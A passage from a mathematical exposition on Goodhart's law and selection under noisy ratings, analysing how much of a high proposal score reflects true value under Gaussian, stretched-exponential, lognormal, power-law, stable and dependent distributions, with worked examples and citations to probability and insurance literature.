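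If sin(ln t) replaces sin(√(ln t)), the share swings from one extreme to the other each time the score is multiplied by about 23. This ratio is not slowly varying, but the formula for the share still holds because a high score still comes from one large term. A funder could see the share rise between scores of 100 and 2,000 and wrongly conclude that true value has the heavier tail.

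## Tails between the Gaussian and the power law

With normal tails, every top proposal has roughly the same mix of value and error. With Pareto tails, nearly every top proposal is almost all one or the other. To see where the change happens, take the densities

f_V(v) proportional to exp(−(v/a)^c) and f_X(x) proportional to exp(−(x/b)^c), for v, x ≥ 0

The shape c sets how quickly the tails fall. The tails are normal when c = 2 and exponential when c = 1. When c is below 1, they are stretched exponentials, which are heavier than any exponential but thinner than any power law. The scales a and b set the typical sizes of value and error. If b = 2a, errors have the same distribution as true values multiplied by 2.

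### The cost of reaching a score

Among proposals rated t, the density of true value is proportional to e^(−C(v)), where

C(v) = (v/a)^c + ((t − v)/b)^c

C(v) can be read as the cost of reaching t with a true value of v and an error of t − v. Each extra unit of cost makes a split about 2.7 times rarer. For a = 1, b = 2 and a score of 10, the costs are:

| Shape c | All value | Half value, half error | All error | Cheapest split |
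|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 31.3 | 25 | 20, with a true value of 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 5, all error |
| 1/2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2, all error |

When c is above 1, each further unit of value or error adds more to C than the last, so a mixture has a lower C than either extreme. When c is below 1, each further unit adds less than the last, so C is lowest when the whole score comes from one component, and an even mixture has a higher C than either extreme. At c = 1, C changes at a constant rate from one extreme to the other. The second derivative of C has the sign of c − 1.

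*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by Thomas and Kwa, shows the same contrast by plotting a triangle of possible pairs of value and error, brighter where a pair is more probable, with contour lines through pairs of equal probability. The contours bulge away from the origin when both variables are normal and bend towards it when both have the same heavy-tailed distribution.

All pairs of true value and error with the same score lie on a straight diagonal line, and the most probable are where that line touches the innermost contour it reaches. If the contours bulge outwards, the line touches in the middle, where the score is a mixture of true value and error. If they bend inwards, it touches at the two axes, where one component is zero. In a third plot, true values are half as large as errors, so the contours reach twice as far along the error axis and the line touches only there. Thomas and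 Kwa place the switch at c = 1 because the contours change there from bulging outwards to bending inwards.

### Thinner than exponential: c above 1

The cheapest split is the one where an extra unit of value costs as much as an extra unit of error:

c·v^(c−1)/a^c = c·(t − v)^(c−1)/b^c

Solving for the ratio of error to value gives (t − v)/v = (b/a)^(c/(c−1)), so the recovered fraction is

1 / (1 + (b/a)^(c/(c−1)))

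| Shape c | Recovered fraction if b = 2a | Recovered fraction if b = 1.1a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1.2 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |

The fraction can also be written as a^q/(a^q + b^q), where q = c/(c − 1). In the normal case q is 2, and the score divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. As c grows, q falls towards 1 and the fraction approaches a/(a + b), which is one third when b = 2a. As c falls towards 1, q grows without limit, and the component with the larger scale makes up almost all of the score even when the scales differ only modestly.

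A theorem in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* supports this calculation. It allows each density to include an extra constant and an extra power of its variable, neither of which affects the most likely split in the limit of high scores. For example, the recovered fraction stays the same if only 1% of proposals have any value. The theorem also shows that the tail of the score has the same shape c and a scale s that satisfies s^q = a^q + b^q. For normal tails, this is the rule that variances add.

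Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1993), in *Densities with Gaussian Tails*, prove a more general result. They replace (v/a)^c with any smooth convex function whose curvature hardly changes over the typical spread of true values around the most likely split. They find this split for a fixed total and approximate the density near it by a normal curve. Given a large total, the components are therefore approximately normal around the most likely split.

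In the family used here, the standard deviation of true value V at score t scales as t^(1−c/2). It is constant for normal tails (c = 2), shrinks as the score rises when c = 3, and grows when c = 1.5. For every c above 1, the standard deviation of the share V/t shrinks like t^(−c/2), so true value makes up nearly the same proportion of each item's score when scores are high.

The same rule applies when value and error have different shapes. Suppose both scales are 1 and the noise has the heavier tail, with 1 < c_X < c_V. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* gives the cheapest true value as approximately

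(c_X/c_V)^(1/(c_V−1)) · t^((c_X−1)/(c_V−1))

With c_V = 2 and c_X = 1.5, this is 0.75·√t. The recovered fraction is 0, but expected true value still grows without limit. As c_X approaches 1, the power of t approaches 0, which agrees with the result that expected true value levels off under exponential noise.

A very small limit for the recovered fraction is a poor guide to the scores that a funder will see. With c = 1.1, b = 2a and a = 1, the limit is 0.05% and the average true value is 0.88. These densities are log-concave, so by the result of Denuit and Dhaene, expected true value never falls as the score rises. At a score of 100 it is therefore at least 0.88, or 0.9% of the score, which is 18 times the limit. Expected true value can approach 0.05% of the score only when the score is in the thousands, and the chance of such a score is below e^(−1000).

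The change at c = 1 is also gradual at realistic scores. With equal scales and c = 1.1, the negative log density is only 7% larger when the score is all signal or all noise than when it is split evenly. At a score that one proposal in a million reaches, the negative log density is roughly 14, so an even split is only about 2.7 times as likely as either extreme. The distribution of the signal's share is still closer to the uniform distribution produced by two exponential tails than to a narrow peak.

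### Heavier than exponential: c below 1

For c below 1, the two ends of the range from 0 to t are cheaper than the middle. As with power laws, the odds that true value is the large term are the ratio of the densities at t:

f_V(t)/f_X(t) = (b/a)·exp(−(t/a)^c + (t/b)^c)

If the scales are equal, the odds between signal and noise are even at every score, as they are for any two identical subexponential densities. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) prove a version of this result for any number of independent subexponential variables with a common distribution in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations of their Sum*. Given a large total, the largest variable accounts for the excess, and the others keep their ordinary distribution.

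As scores rise, proposals separate into those with mostly true value and those with mostly noise, but more slowly here than with Pareto tails. For c = 1/2 and a = b = 1, about one proposal in 680 scores 100 or more. Of those that score 100, 16% still have a true-value share between 25% and 75%. At a score of 400, which one proposal in 10 million reaches, only 1.5% have a share in that range.

If the scales differ, the exponent in the odds grows in size like t^c. The odds then go to 0 or infinity faster than any power of t. When errors have the larger scale, the full-reversion theorem applies however small the difference, and when true values have the larger scale, recovery is full. For c = 1/2, a = 1 and b = 2, direct integration gives:

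| Score t | Proposals rated t or more | m(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 19.0 |
| 400 | 1 in 81,000 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 million | 7.5 |
| limit | | 6.0 |

The average proposal has a true value of 6. Proposals rated about 100 have an expected true value three times as high, but most of that gain disappears by a score of 400. A funder with 100,000 proposals would therefore do better to back those rated around 100 than those rated highest. If we swap the two scales, the last column gives the expected error, and a proposal rated 1,000 has an expected true value of 992.5.

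A smaller difference in scale matters only at much higher scores. With b = 1.05a and c = 1/2, the odds fall from nearly even to 0.39 to 1 only at a score of about 1,700a, which fewer than one proposal in 10¹⁵ reaches. A funder would therefore see what looks like an even split, although the limit is full reversion.

Armendáriz and Loulakis also describe how far the largest variable exceeds a cutoff. The excess is approximately exponential for stretched exponentials and lognormals, and Pareto for power laws. For c = 1/2 and a = 1, the excess averages about 2√t, which is 2% of a cutoff of 10,000. Dividing the mean true value by a very high cutoff therefore gives nearly the same answer as dividing it by the mean score, as with normal tails.

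### Curvature matters more than weight

Inverse Gaussian pairs have light tails but split the score between items, so the weight of the tails does not settle which kind of split occurs. Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, identifies what does. He takes two independent, non-negative variables with the same density f and studies the share of one of them when their sum is exactly t. The deciding property is the curvature of ln f far out in the tail:

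- If ln f is eventually concave, the share tends to one half in every item.
- If ln f is eventually convex, the share tends to 0 or 1, with even odds.

Curvature alone is not enough, because the density at other splits must also vanish as the score t grows. Gamma pairs fail this condition because the signal's share has the same beta distribution at every score, whether the shape parameter makes their log-densities concave or convex.

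He illustrates this with the densities

e^(−x−√x) and e^(−x+√x)

up to constants. Both tails are light, and the first is the thinner of the two. But two variables with the first density split the score between items, while two with the heavier second density split it within each item.

As in a gamma pair, the exponential factor e^(−x) does not affect the split. The first density therefore gives the same split of any exact score as the stretched exponential with c = 1/2, although a score of 100 is vastly rarer. For the second density, only the factor e^(√x) affects the split, and it weakly favours mixtures. Even at a score of 10,000, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.08.

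Thomas and Kwa's switch at c = 1 is therefore a change in the curvature of ln f. In their family, this change coincides with the boundary between light and heavy tails because a single exponent controls both curvature and tail weight. Relatedly, the failure rate f(x)/P(X > x) falls with x when ln f is convex and rises when ln f is concave, although an aside in Lehtomaa's paper states the reverse.

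### Lognormal pairs

A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. Let ln V and ln X have means ln a and ln b and the same standard deviation σ, so that a and b are again scales. If a = b, a high score is almost entirely value or almost entirely error, with even odds. If the scales differ, the odds that true value is the large term are

f_V(t)/f_X(t) = (t/√(ab))^(−Δ), where Δ = ln(b/a)/σ²

A difference in scale thus changes the odds by a power of t, as a gap Δ between the indices of two power laws does. The recovered fraction is 0 for any b > a, but full reversion also requires t times the odds to vanish.

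Size-biasing gives the exact boundary. Multiplying a lognormal density by v produces another lognormal density with the same σ and a scale larger by a factor of e^(σ²). The size-biased variable V* therefore has scale a·e^(σ²), and expected true value at high scores depends on how this compares with b:

- If b > a·e^(σ²), the noise outweighs V*, and m(t) returns to E[V].
- If b = a·e^(σ²), the noise has the same distribution as V*, and m(t) tends to 2E[V].
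- If a < b < a·e^(σ²), m(t) grows without limit, roughly like t^(1−Δ).

For σ = 0.5, full reversion requires errors only 1.28 times as large as true values. The factor rises to 2.7 for σ = 1 and 55 for σ = 2. A funder can therefore tolerate large errors more safely when true values are spread more widely on a logarithmic scale.

If the two logarithms have different standard deviations, the variable with the larger one accounts for nearly all of a sufficiently high score, whatever the scales. The odds then contain a factor exp(−K·(ln t)²) for some constant K, which goes to 0 faster than any power of t if K is positive and to infinity if K is negative. In the limit, recovery is full if the variable with the larger standard deviation is the signal, and reversion is full if it is the noise.

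### Why power laws tolerate a difference in scale

Doubling all errors makes a large error of a given size cheaper. The saving depends on the tail:

| Tail of the errors before doubling | Reduction in the cost of an error of size t |
|---|---|
| exp(−t^c) | (1 − 2^(−c))·t^c |
| Lognormal | about ln 2·ln t/σ² |
| Power law with index α | α·ln 2 |

The saving grows with t in the first two rows, so the errors' advantage eventually becomes overwhelming. For a power law, the saving is constant, and the odds between value and error approach a fixed number determined by the tail constants.

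This insensitivity to scale is the defining property of regular variation. Resnick and Rootzén, who use such tails to model data traffic, state it as

P(X > xt)/P(X > t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞, for every x > 0

The effect of doubling the errors therefore does not change steadily from thin tails to heavy ones:

| Tails of value and error, with errors twice as large | Recovered fraction | Expected true value as the score rises |
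|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | grows in proportion to the score |
| c = 1.1 | 0.0005 | grows in proportion to the score |
| Exponential | 0 | levels off at twice the average |
| c = 1/2 | 0 | returns to the average |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0 | grows roughly like t^0.31 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.20 | grows in proportion to the score |

The tails grow heavier down the table, but the outlook for extreme selection is worst in the middle rows. A funder who learns that errors have a heavier tail than an exponential cannot conclude that extreme selection is useless, even if errors are also larger than true values.

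Tails can tolerate rescaling without being regularly varying. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give the example

P(X > x) ≈ x^(−γ + sin(ln ln x))

This tail behaves locally like a power law whose index drifts between γ − √2 and γ + √2. They give the range as γ ± 1, which leaves out the effect of the sine's drift. If γ = 3 and errors are distributed like true values multiplied by 2, true value's share of a high score never settles and keeps drifting between 4% and 25% as the score increases. Moving from one extreme to the other takes an enormous range of scores, because ln t must grow about 23-fold.

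### Scores built from many terms

Relative probability also explains how a score can switch from one kind of split to the other as it rises. Suppose a proposal's true value is the sum of 500 independent benefits, its error is the sum of 500 independent mistakes, and all 1,000 terms have the same power-law distribution with index 4. A score far above average can come from many slightly favourable terms or from one huge term.

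Berger and colleagues analyse this competition for sums of n independent terms with the same distribution. If the terms have mean 0, standard deviation σ and tail index β > 2, and slightly more than a finite variance, a result they attribute to Nagaev gives

P(sum ≥ x) ≈ P(Z ≥ x/(σ√n)) + n·P(one term > x)

where Z is a standard normal variable and x is at least of order √n. The first part covers the collective route, whose cost grows like x². The second covers the single large term, whose cost grows only like ln x, so it must win eventually. The change happens at roughly √((β − 2)·ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

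For the 1,000 terms, this level is about 3.7 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 10,000 draws. Below it, a high score typically comes from both benefits and mistakes. Well above it, one term accounts for most of the excess, and that term is equally likely to be a benefit or a mistake. The recovered fraction, measured from the average score, is one half in both ranges.

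## Pairs whose split is proportional at every score

With 500 benefits and 500 mistakes that share one distribution, true value averages half the score at every level. The proof requires no information about the tails.

Suppose V and X are independent and have the same distribution, with a finite mean. Exchanging them changes neither their joint distribution nor their sum, so E[V | U = t] = E[X | U = t]. These two expectations add up to t, and therefore

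m(t) = t/2

at every score. If V and X cannot be negative, the mean may even be infinite, because V must then lie between 0 and t. Denuit and Robert treat the result as well known and point out its best-known use in insurance: it is the key step in Panjer's recursion, a standard method for computing the distribution of total claims.

### Scores built from identical pieces

The same argument gives other fractions. Let V be the sum of j pieces and X the sum of n − j more, where all n pieces are independent and have the same distribution. By symmetry, each piece has an expected size of t/n given the score, so

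m(t) = (j/n)·t

If 600 of the 1,000 terms are benefits and the terms average zero, then 60% of any score is true value on average. m(t) stays linear even where most of the score comes from a single huge term instead of many small ones, because that term is a benefit 60% of the time.

Some of the pieces may be zero. Suppose a proposal has ν_V possible benefits and ν_X possible mistakes, each of which occurs with the same probability p, and all that occur have the same size distribution. Each possible event is then one piece, and

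m(t) = ν_V/(ν_V + ν_X) · t

Denuit and Robert derive this formula for binomial counts and find the same form for Poisson and negative binomial counts. In the Poisson case, ν_V and ν_X are the average numbers of benefits and mistakes. In the negative binomial case, they are the shape parameters, and the other parameter must be the same for both counts.

As in the Pareto case, their proof compares the densities of V* + X and V + X* at t. Size-biasing a compound Poisson sum adds one independent event, whose size has the size-biased distribution. If benefits and mistakes have the same size distribution, V* + X and V + X* are both distributed like U plus that extra event, so their densities cancel and leave the ratio of the means, ν_V to ν_X. For negative binomial counts, size-biasing also adds a geometric number of ordinary events, and the densities cancel in the same way.

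### Infinitely divisible distributions

A Poisson count of events in a year is the sum of twelve independent monthly counts, or of 365 daily ones. A distribution that can be split this way into any number of pieces is infinitely divisible. Because the pieces can be as small as we like, V can be the sum of any fraction r of them, not just a multiple of 1/n for a fixed n.

The characteristic function of U is φ_U(s) = E[e^(isU)], and a sum of independent variables has the product of their characteristic functions. If U is the sum of n independent, identically distributed pieces, each piece has the characteristic function φ_U^(1/n), and a sum of j pieces has φ_U^(j/n). For an infinitely divisible U, we can therefore choose any r between 0 and 1, give independent V and X the characteristic functions φ_U^r and φ_U^(1−r), and obtain m(t) = rt.

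For a particular family, the logarithms of φ_V and φ_X must be multiples of the same function, and r is V's multiplier divided by the sum of the two multipliers.

| Pair | What V and X must have in common | Fraction r |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 0 | nothing more | σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) |
| Gamma with shapes a and b | rate | a/(a + b) |
| Compound Poisson with ν_V and ν_X events on average | distribution of event sizes | ν_V/(ν_V + ν_X) |
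| Symmetric stable with scales γ_V and γ_X | index α | γ_V^α/(γ_V^α + γ_X^α) |

The first fraction is the reliability k, and the second is the mean of the beta distribution that describes the share of true value in a gamma pair.

### The exact condition

The construction also has a converse. If V and X are independent with finite means, and φ_U is never zero, then m(t) = rt at every score exactly when φ_V = φ_U^r.

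To prove it, note that m(t) = rt at every score means that V − rU averages zero among the items with any given score. This is equivalent to

E[(V − rU)·e^(isU)] = 0 for every s

because only the zero function has a Fourier transform that vanishes everywhere. Differentiating φ_U gives φ_U′(s) = i·E[U·e^(isU)]. By independence, i·E[V·e^(isU)] equals φ_V′(s)·φ_X(s). The condition therefore becomes

φ_V′·φ_X = r·φ_U′

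Dividing both sides by φ_U = φ_V·φ_X gives

φ_V′/φ_V = r·φ_U′/φ_U

The two sides are the derivatives of ln φ_V and r·ln φ_U. Both functions are 0 at s = 0, so they are equal everywhere, and φ_V = φ_U^r. Every step also works in reverse.

If φ_U has zeros, as it does when the pieces are uniform, the equation φ_V′·φ_X = r·φ_U′ is still the exact condition, but we cannot extend the logarithms past a zero. Non-negative variables avoid this problem because we can use the Laplace transform E[e^(−sU)], as Blier-Wong does, which is always positive. E[V·e^(−sU)] is also finite for s > 0, even if V has an infinite mean. With Laplace transforms in place of characteristic functions, the same proof covers every non-negative pair.

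The condition rules out full reversion at every score. If V is shifted to have mean zero, full reversion everywhere would mean m(t) = 0 for all t, so r = 0 and φ_V = 1, which is possible only if V is constant. So if true value varies at all, some scores must carry information about it, even when the highest ones do not.

It also gives a quick test: the mean and variance of V must both be the same fraction r of those of U, because they determine the first two coefficients in the power series of ln φ. For exponential value with rate 1 and exponential error with rate 0.5, V contributes one third of the mean score but only one fifth of the variance, so the split cannot be proportional at every score. If only the means are out of proportion, subtracting them first can make the split exactly proportional, as it does for normal pairs.

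Insurers often charge pool members in proportion to their expected losses. According to Denuit and Robert, *Weighted risk capital allocations in the presence of systematic risk* (Furman, Kuznetsov and Zitikis, 2018) studied when the conditional mean is exactly such a fixed fraction of the total, which depends on the means. Denuit and Robert object to the proportional rule in general because two members with equal expected losses pay the same even if one member's losses vary far more. For independent losses with finite variances, this objection does not apply when the split is exactly proportional, because equal expected losses then imply equal variances.

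Statisticians studied straight-line conditional means decades earlier. Laha (1956), in *On a Characterization of the Stable Law with Finite Expectation*, started from the theorem that two independent variables must both be normal if two weighted sums of them, with all weights non-zero, are independent of each other. Laha replaced the independence of the sums with the weaker requirement that one sum have a straight-line conditional mean given the other.

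The exact condition shows how stable laws arise from a requirement of this kind. Suppose errors are distributed like true values multiplied by b. A proportional split then requires

ln φ_V(bs) = ((1 − r)/r)·ln φ_V(s)

If the split stays proportional for every positive b, with r allowed to depend on b, then ln φ_V must be a power of |s| on each side of zero. Stable laws have exactly this form.

### Stable laws and the Cauchy pair

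A distribution is stable if the sum of independent copies has the same distribution as one copy, apart from a change of scale and a shift. The symmetric stable laws have the characteristic function

φ(s) = e^(−(γ|s|)^α)

where γ is the scale and the index α is at most 2. The normal distribution has α = 2, and the Cauchy distribution has α = 1. For α below 2, the tail is a power law with index α and a tail constant proportional to γ^α. The fraction r therefore equals p, the fraction that tail constants determine for very high scores, but for stable pairs it applies at every score. For a Cauchy pair with errors twice as large as true values, r is one third.

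A Cauchy variable V has no mean, so the proof with finite means does not apply. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the conditional mean is still finite. A stable density has a single peak, so between the peak and any point x it is at least as high as it is at x. The area under the density over that interval is at most 1, so the distance from the peak to x times the density at x is also at most 1. Therefore v·f_X(t − v) stays bounded as v varies, and its average over the distribution of V is finite.

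They then recover the densities from the characteristic functions and prove m(t) = rt for independent stable variables centred at zero. The formula also holds for skewed stable variables that share an index and skewness, except when α = 1, where it needs a correction because rescaling a skewed variable also shifts it.

For a concrete case, let V and X be Cauchy with scales 1 and 2:

f_V(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²)) and f_X(x) = 2/(π(4 + x²))

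The scales add, so U is Cauchy with scale 3 and density 3/(π(9 + t²)). Direct integration gives

∫ v·f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) dv = t/(π(9 + t²))

and dividing by the density of U gives m(t) = t/3. The integral converges because the integrand falls like 1/|v|³. Without the factor f_X(t − v), it would fall only like 1/|v|, which is why V has no mean.

The density of V given U = t is

2(9 + t²) / (3π·(1 + v²)·(4 + (t − v)²))

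At a score of 1, this density has a single peak, at a true value of 0.18. About 82% of proposals with that score have a true value between −1 and 2, and 38% have a negative true value. At a score of 50, which 2% of proposals exceed, the density has two peaks, near 0 and near 50. About 63% of these proposals have a true value within 10 points of 0, and 30% have one within 10 points of 50. Only 5% have a true value between 10 and 40, although the mean of 16.7 lies in that range. The second peak appears at a score of about 5.4, and m(t) equals t/3 both below and above that score.

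Kelley's estimates vary less than the true values, but for the Cauchy pair (α = 1), the estimate U/3 has exactly the same distribution as V. Miao and colleagues show that estimates are more concentrated than true values when α is above 1 and more spread out when α is below 1.

For insurance pools, an index below 1 reverses the usual preference for sharing losses. Suppose two members have positive stable losses with α = 1/2, and the second member's scale is four times the first's. Both would be better off outside the pool. The first member, for example, pays one third of the total, which has the same distribution as three times that member's own loss.

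### The spread around the line

A straight line for m(t) does not show whether the split is within each item or between items, but the spread of true value around the line does. Bolger and Harkness (1965), in *Characterizations of Some Distributions by Conditional Moments*, credit Laha with a necessary and sufficient condition for the straight line and add a second assumption about the conditional variance:

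Var(V | U = t) = r(1 − r)·u(t)

For various choices of the function u, they determine the distributions of V and X explicitly.

The function u(t) is the expected sum of the squared sizes of the pieces that make up a score of t. To see why, suppose we know the sizes of the pieces but not which ones belong to V. If there are very many pieces, each belongs to V with probability r, almost independently of the others, so the variance of V given the sizes is close to r(1 − r) times the sum of their squares. When the pieces are all small, this sum is small and every item contains both value and error. If one piece makes up nearly the whole score, the sum is close to t² and the item is nearly all value or nearly all error.

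Four pairs with m(t) = t/3 cover the range:

| Pair | u(t) | Standard deviation of V/U at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variances 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.016 |
| Poisson, means in the ratio 1 to 2 | t | 0.067 |
| Gamma, shapes 1 and 2, equal rates | t²/4 | 0.24 |
| Cauchy, scales 1 and 2 | t² + 9 | 0.47 |

The standard deviation would also be 0.47 if the scores of one third of the proposals were all value and the scores of the rest were all error. Bolger and Harkness's theorem doesn't cover the Cauchy pair, because it requires the score to have a finite variance, but the pair's conditional variance is finite and has the same form.

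Among proposals rated 50, 95% have a true value between 15.1 and 18.3 in the normal pair, compared with about 0.6% in the Cauchy pair.

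## When true value and noise are dependent

The results so far assume that a reviewer's error is independent of the proposal's quality. Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's posts doubted this assumption. Without it, the tails of value and error no longer determine how much of a high score is true value, and the selected proposals can be worse than average.

### The objection and the replies

According to a review published under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, it is implausible that true value and noise are independent, because people usually worry about Goodhart's law when a measure behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. A smart expert can normally recognize a good research proposal, but may fail to if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In such situations, the score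 may be unrelated to true value or may even fall as true value rises.

Another commenter objects to the sum U = V + X itself. The sum holds for any two unrelated quantities U and V if X is defined as U − V. But X then depends on V, and selecting a large U mostly selects a large X.

Thomas and Kwa agree that independence is a strong assumption, but they wanted to show that selection can fail even when error is independent of value. They think failures caused by dependence are more important overall, but other researchers had already formalized those, and Thomas and Kwa knew of no simple assumption that would produce them. They find independence reasonable for a toy model because some features of a proposal raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated wording and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the proposal. But they also expect complicated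 plans to have both larger effects and larger rating errors.

When value and error are both heavy-tailed, independence is one of several assumptions about their joint distribution that give definite answers. In a further exchange about this case, one author replied that any prediction needs an assumption about the joint distribution, that independence is unrealistic, and that there is no obvious way to weaken it. The questioner went too far in concluding that we can predict effectively nothing without independence.

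### Normal pairs with a covariance

Let V and X be jointly normal with mean 0, variances σ_V² and σ_X², and covariance c. The covariance of V with the score is σ_V² + c, and the variance of the score is σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the line that predicts V from U:

m(t) = t · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c)

When c = 0, the slope is the reliability k. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same fraction for proposals above a high cutoff, assuming true values vary more than errors. They add that a positive covariance lowers the expected true value, because error then accounts for more of the score.

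This is correct under their assumption, but not in general. The score divides between value and error in the ratio σ_V² + c to σ_X² + c, and adding the same positive amount to both terms brings the ratio closer to 1. A positive covariance therefore lowers the fraction when true values vary more than errors, raises it when errors vary more, and leaves it at one half when the variances are equal. The derivative of the fraction with respect to c accordingly has the sign of σ_X² − σ_V².

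| Covariance c | Correlation of V and X | Fraction if σ_V = 1, σ_X = 2 | Fraction if σ_V = 2, σ_X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

The fraction is negative when c is below −σ_V². Each extra point of true value then lowers the average error by more than one point, so better proposals get lower ratings on average. In the last row with σ_X = 2, a proposal rated 5 has an expected true value of −1.25, and 91% of proposals with that rating are worse than average. c can be this low only if errors vary more than true values, because c cannot be below −σ_V·σ_X. Majka and El-Mhamdi's assumption therefore excludes this case.

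The commenter's case of unrelated quantities lies exactly on the boundary. If U and V are independent and X = U − V, then c = −σ_V² and the fraction is 0. Writing the score as a sum is therefore harmless, but we learn nothing from it until we know how V and X vary together.

When true value V and noise X are jointly normal with covariance c, each item's score is still split between the two. The variance of V at a given score is (σ_V²σ_X² − c²)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c), which does not change as the score rises.

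### A shared heavy-tailed factor

Suppose ambitious proposals do more good and also impress reviewers more than they should. Write Z for a proposal's ambition, and let

V = aZ + V′ and X = bZ + X′

with a and b positive. Z, V′ and X′ are independent and non-negative, and have regular power-law densities with the same tail index α. Their tail constants are 1, d_V and d_X. The score is

U = (a + b)Z + V′ + X′

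and multiplying Z by a + b multiplies its tail constant by (a + b)^α. As with two Pareto variables, a very high score almost always comes from one large term, but now there are three candidates:

| Large term | Relative odds | Share of the score that is true value |
|---|---|---|
| Z | (a + b)^α | a/(a + b) |
| V′ | d_V | 1 |
| X′ | d_X | 0 |

Averaging the shares with these odds gives the recovered fraction:

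[a(a + b)^(α−1) + d_V] / [(a + b)^α + d_V + d_X]

For a = 1, b = 3, α = 2 and d_V = d_X = 1, this is (4 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 5/18, or about 28%. Of 18 proposals with a very high rating, about 16 are rated that highly because of their ambition, and one quarter of their score is true value. Of the other two, one has a score that is almost all true value and the other has a score that is almost all error.

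With a shared factor, each high score is therefore again split between true value and noise, even though every tail is a power law. If V′ and X′ have thinner tails than Z, true value makes up the same fraction, a/(a + b), of nearly every top proposal's score.

A funder who knew both tails exactly but assumed independence would get the wrong answer. V has tail constant 1² + 1 = 2 and X has 3² + 1 = 10, so the formula for independent pairs gives p = 1/6 instead of 5/18. It also implies that five in six top proposals are ordinary proposals with huge errors, when the true figure is one in 18.

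The formula also holds for negative a, as long as a + b is positive. Z then measures something that raises the rating but lowers true value, like the manipulation in the review's example. With a = −1 and the other numbers unchanged, the recovered fraction is (−2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = −1/6, so expected true value falls without limit as the score rises.

Manipulation can dominate the top scores even when it is rare. Suppose V′ and X′ are standard normal, and only one proposal in 1,000 contains manipulation, with a strength Z that is Pareto with index 2 and minimum 1. Each unit of manipulation still subtracts 1 from true value and adds 3 to the error. Numerical integration gives:

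| Score t | Proposals at that score with manipulation | m(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 62% | about 0 |
| 10 | nearly all | −4.3 |

Without manipulation, m(t) would be t/2. Up to a score of 4, m(t) would look almost the same to the funder, who would therefore have little warning from ordinary ratings of what happens at 10.

### A shared magnitude

Complicated plans may have larger effects and larger rating errors without being better or more overrated on average. We can model this by multiplying an independent normal true value and error by the same random magnitude W. For any fixed W, the expected true value at score t is kt, because W changes both variances by the same factor. Averaging over W therefore leaves m(t) = kt at every score, whatever the distribution of W. In Neyman's trials of unknown precision, by contrast, only the errors' standard deviation varied,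 and expected quality fell as results rose over a range of high results.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* guessed that heavy tails would not separate the items under elliptical distributions, in which contours of equal probability are ellipses. The shared magnitude produces such distributions, and the guess is right. If V and X have Student's t distributions with tail index 3, and errors are twice as large as true values, the recovered fraction is 0.20, compared with 1/9 if V and X were independent.

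At very high scores, the distribution of the true-value share has a single peak at 0.20, but it does not narrow as the score rises. The share is between 0 and 0.4 for 63% of proposals and below 0 for 19%. V and X have zero covariance in this example, so uncorrelated errors alone do not justify using the formula for independent power laws.

### Dependence too weak to change the fraction

Some forms of dependence leave the recovered fraction unchanged. Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert extend their analysis of power-law pairs to the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern copula. A copula is a rule for joining two separate distributions into a joint one. This copula gives the joint density

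f_V(v)·f_X(x)·[1 + θ·(1 − 2F_V(v))·(1 − 2F_X(x))]

where F_V(v) = P(V ≤ v), F_X(x) = P(X ≤ x), and θ lies between −1 and 1. Positive θ makes large values and large errors occur together more often.

The bracket never exceeds 2, so proposals with both a large value and a large error remain negligible. When the error is very large, F_X is close to 1 and the bracket becomes 1 − θ + 2θF_V(v). This averages to 1 over the distribution of V, so the total weight of proposals with a huge error does not change. The same argument applies to proposals with a huge true value. The fraction p for equal tail indices therefore stays the same, and so does the growth like t^(1−Δ) when the noise's tail index is smaller by Δ < 1.

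What changes is the ordinary-sized part of the score. Among proposals with a huge error, the average true value is no longer E[V] but

E[V] + θ·(E[max(V₁, V₂)] − E[V])

where V₁ and V₂ are two independent draws of V. With θ = 1, this is the expected true value of the better of two random proposals, and with θ = −1, it is that of the worse one.

When Δ exceeds 1, this average is the limit of m(t). If true value has tail index 4 and minimum 1, and error has tail index 2, the limit under independence is 1.33, the ordinary mean of true value. With the copula, the limit ranges from 1.14 to 1.52 depending on θ. Any negative θ puts it below the mean, so selecting extreme scores is slightly worse than choosing at random.

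The copula and the shared factor differ in how often extreme true values and extreme errors occur in the same proposal. Under the copula, a proposal in the top 1% by true value has at most a 2% chance of being in the top 1% by error. In the shared-factor example with a = 1 and b = 3, the corresponding chance tends to one half as the top fraction shrinks. To find out which model applies, a funder should therefore check whether the largest errors occur in unusually valuable proposals, because an overall correlation does not show this.

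### Unbiased errors that make selection harmful

A funder might require only that errors average zero at every level of quality. This forces c = 0, and hence independence, if the pair is jointly normal, but it guarantees very little for other pairs.

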